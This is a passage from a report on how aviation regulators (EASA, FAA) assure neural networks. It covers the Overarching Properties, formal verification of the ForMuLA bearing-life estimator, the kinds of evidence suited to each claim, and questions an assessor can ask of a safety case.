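Some pilots want a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reported that the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for such applications. Taken literally, this would exclude most networks that anyone wants to install, since researchers have fully explained only a few small ones. It would also exclude a network that a verifier has checked for every input if nobody could explain how it works, even though such a proof is stronger evidence about the network's outputs than a plausible explanation.

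EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to add the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. That year it also released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards these more specific requirements, and that at demonstrations in Cologne, developers had shown AI systems for cockpits and certification. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, says this phase of the work runs from 2024 to 2027.

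The detailed methods are supposed to come partly from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that European and American engineers are writing together. Kirov confirmed in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* that the standard was still in development in 2026.

### How the FAA's approach differs

EASA writes general guidance first and refines it as companies apply it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work with companies on particular systems and write general rules from that experience. A working group that included the FAA and NASA developed a framework for such cases, the Overarching Properties. An applicant can propose its own kinds of evidence, provided that they establish three things:

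- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want from it.
- Correctness: the system does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each claim into smaller claims until every one rests directly on evidence, as in a safety case.

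Innocuity is hard to show for a network. In ordinary software, an engineer can find a function that isn't covered by any requirement and delete it or show that it never runs. Nobody can isolate a network's unintended behaviour in this way, so the applicant has to argue about outputs instead, for example by proving limits on them for every input in the domain.

Luettig and colleagues tried both approaches on a small system that identifies which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's computer. The system passes several currents through the lamp, measures the voltages, and gives the resulting curve to two networks. One rejects unfamiliar curves and the other names the colour of the lamp. Confusing two colours has no effect on safety, but mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which is catastrophic. Because these errors differ so much in severity, an overall accuracy figure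 would be poor evidence of the system's safety.

The system met key EASA objectives, but many others didn't apply because they concern human users. Applying the Overarching Properties exposed several defeaters in the argument for the networks. This favours the FAA's framework, since a safety case is largely meant to find weaknesses. But each applicant has to construct a new argument, and the regulator has to judge it without an agreed list.

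The FAA has continued this approach with a much more critical system. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties at the highest assurance level.

### ForMuLA: estimating how long a bearing will last

ForMuLA, a project that EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on in April 2023, is one of the most complete attempts to fit formal proofs into certification. Its network uses measurements taken over time to estimate a bearing's remaining useful life, the time until the bearing needs replacement. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate, so an error doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight, but an overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

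The obvious requirement is that the estimate be accurate, but no formula gives the true life of every bearing, so a verifier has nothing to compare the estimate with. The engineers instead specified properties that any sensible estimate should have. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three types, which Collins proposed as a benchmark:

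- Robustness: a small change in the measurements changes the estimate only a little.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when the measurements shift steadily by between 5% and 20%. More wear, for instance, shouldn't lengthen the estimated life.
- "If-then" ranges: if the measurements lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The project used "stability" for the first property around data points and "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the domain. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, meaning that they constrain how the estimator behaves without defining the right estimate. An estimator that returned 500 hours for every bearing would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never rise with wear. An if-then range could exclude it, for example by requiring an estimate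 below 100 hours when vibration is severe.

The engineers wanted stability throughout the domain, but proving that at once was too expensive. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore verified local properties around the records in the test set. For a record t, stability has the form

for every x with ‖x − t‖∞ ≤ δ:  |f(x) − f(t)| ≤ ε

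Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a local property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for later work the question of how well these local results represent the whole domain.

A simple argument shows what would close that gap. Suppose every input in the domain lies within δ/2 of some test record. Take any two inputs x and x′ that are within δ/2 of each other, and let t be a record within δ/2 of x. Both inputs then lie within δ of t, so

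|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |f(t) − f(x′)| ≤ 2ε

The local proofs would then together form a proof for the whole domain, with a tolerance twice as large. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, covering the domain takes 10 records for one input, 100 for two, 100,000 for five (as in the ACAS Xu networks), and 10^100 for a hundred. A bearing estimator that reads several measurements at many moments can easily have a hundred inputs, so no test set can cover its domain in this way.

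Real measurements probably occupy only a small part of the domain, so these figures understate the value of the local proofs. How much they understate it is an empirical question that depends on whether the test records represent the bearings in service. ForMuLA assessed the quality of its data with statistical methods.

| Claim about the estimator | Evidence in the project | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
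| The estimate is stable near test records | Formal proofs, with simulation to look for violations | Inputs far from every record |
| The estimate responds sensibly to wear near those records | Formal proofs, with simulation | Other patterns of wear |
| The data are good enough | Statistical checks | Conditions that nobody recorded |
| The estimate is accurate | Comparison with known bearing lives | Bearings unlike those in the tests |

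EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can support several key objectives in EASA's guidance, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The benchmark had three versions of the estimator, with different numbers of filters and input sizes, so that developers could measure how well the tools scale.

Collins also used a verifier on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer reported that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The analysis also found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Certification needs results like these because they can reveal specific unintended behaviour, such as this failure, that engineers can correct before a flight.

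### What each kind of evidence can support

The easiest mistake to make in a safety case is to use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* recommends choosing a method for each property the network must have and linking the result to that property.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
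| One output is right | Comparison with a known answer or an independent measurement | The reference is correct, and the input describes the real situation |
| A property holds for all inputs in a domain | A proof from a sound verifier, preferably with a certificate that another program has checked | The property expresses the need, inputs stay in the domain, and the running program matches the proof |
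| The network fails rarely on average | Independent random tests with a confidence limit | The tests come from the conditions of use, and the system doesn't change |
| The system stays safe over time | A reachable set, an invariant, or a monitor with a verified fallback controller | The model includes everything the real system can do, including delays |
| The network uses a particular internal mechanism | Interventions on its units, and correct predictions about new inputs | No other mechanism fits the same results but behaves differently elsewhere |

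The bearing estimator could have a low average error on a thousand bearings yet give unstable estimates for some, or be proven stable yet have a high average error. Evidence about the mechanism rarely settles a safety claim alone, but it can help testers choose what to test. If researchers find that the network relies mostly on one vibration sensor, the team should test what happens when that sensor fails.

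### Requiring a process instead of a result

A standard can require a demonstrated result, such as a failure rate below a limit, or a process, such as an independent review of the data. IEC 61508 requires a calculated result for random hardware failures but mostly a process for software. EASA's W-shaped process combines the two. The ISO/IEC 42119-3 draft gives guidance on methods but sets no result that a system must reach.

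The best reason to accept process evidence is that test results are sometimes impossible to get. For a continuously acting function at IEC 61508's level 4, a test would have to run for about 34,000 years without a failure. A process can also catch mistakes that no test addresses. For example, a team that has to write down its system's operating domain may notice that nobody has considered snow. Luettig and colleagues credit aviation's rigorous certification for its decades of safety, and most of that certification concerns how companies work.

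But that record comes from software that people wrote from requirements, and there is little experience of whether similar discipline makes trained networks safe. The eight VerticalCAS networks that Teuber and colleagues analysed give a reason for doubt. They share one design, yet only two passed, and an audit of how engineers built them could hardly have separated those two from the rest. Teams can also satisfy process requirements with paperwork, such as a thorough report on the completeness of their data, even though no one can measure completeness.

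Process evidence is reasonable for claims that no available method can settle, as long as the consequences of being wrong are limited. It is a poor substitute for a test or a proof where one is possible. The plant's shut-off is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 500, and 1,500 independent demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. A regulator can ask for that test or, for a network with five inputs, a proof.

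Cofer proposed starting with the two easiest cases. At DAL D, where failures have only minor effects, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. Simple networks with a few well-defined inputs could be approved up to DAL A if the team follows the full learning process and uses formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. Complex vision networks would have to wait. Adding a monitor and a fallback controller may let some of them enter service sooner, because the safety case then depends mainly on those two components.

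### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can use the following questions to find the weak points of a safety case before going through its evidence in detail.

1. What harm must not occur, and how often would be tolerable? Without a figure or a defined category, nobody can say whether the evidence is sufficient.
2. What is the domain, and what does the system do outside it? "The network performs well in normal conditions" defines neither.
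3. Which claims rest on proofs, which on samples and which on the team's process? Ask for a list, and check each claim against the table of evidence.
4. Could a useless network satisfy every property that the team proved? For stability and monotonicity, a network that always gives the same estimate could.
5. Do the proofs cover the whole domain or only the surroundings of test points? In the second case, ask how far inputs in service lie from the nearest point.
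6. Did anyone use the test data to choose or improve the network? If so, the measured failure rate is probably too low, and the team needs fresh data.
7. Does the installed program match the one in the proof, including its weights, arithmetic, software versions, preprocessing and hardware?
8. Which defeaters did the team consider, and what evidence removed each one? An empty list usually means that nobody looked.
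9. Which changes will reopen the case? Retraining should always do so, and so should a new sensor, a new processor or a new group of users. The case should name the person who will notice the change and has the authority to take the system out of service.
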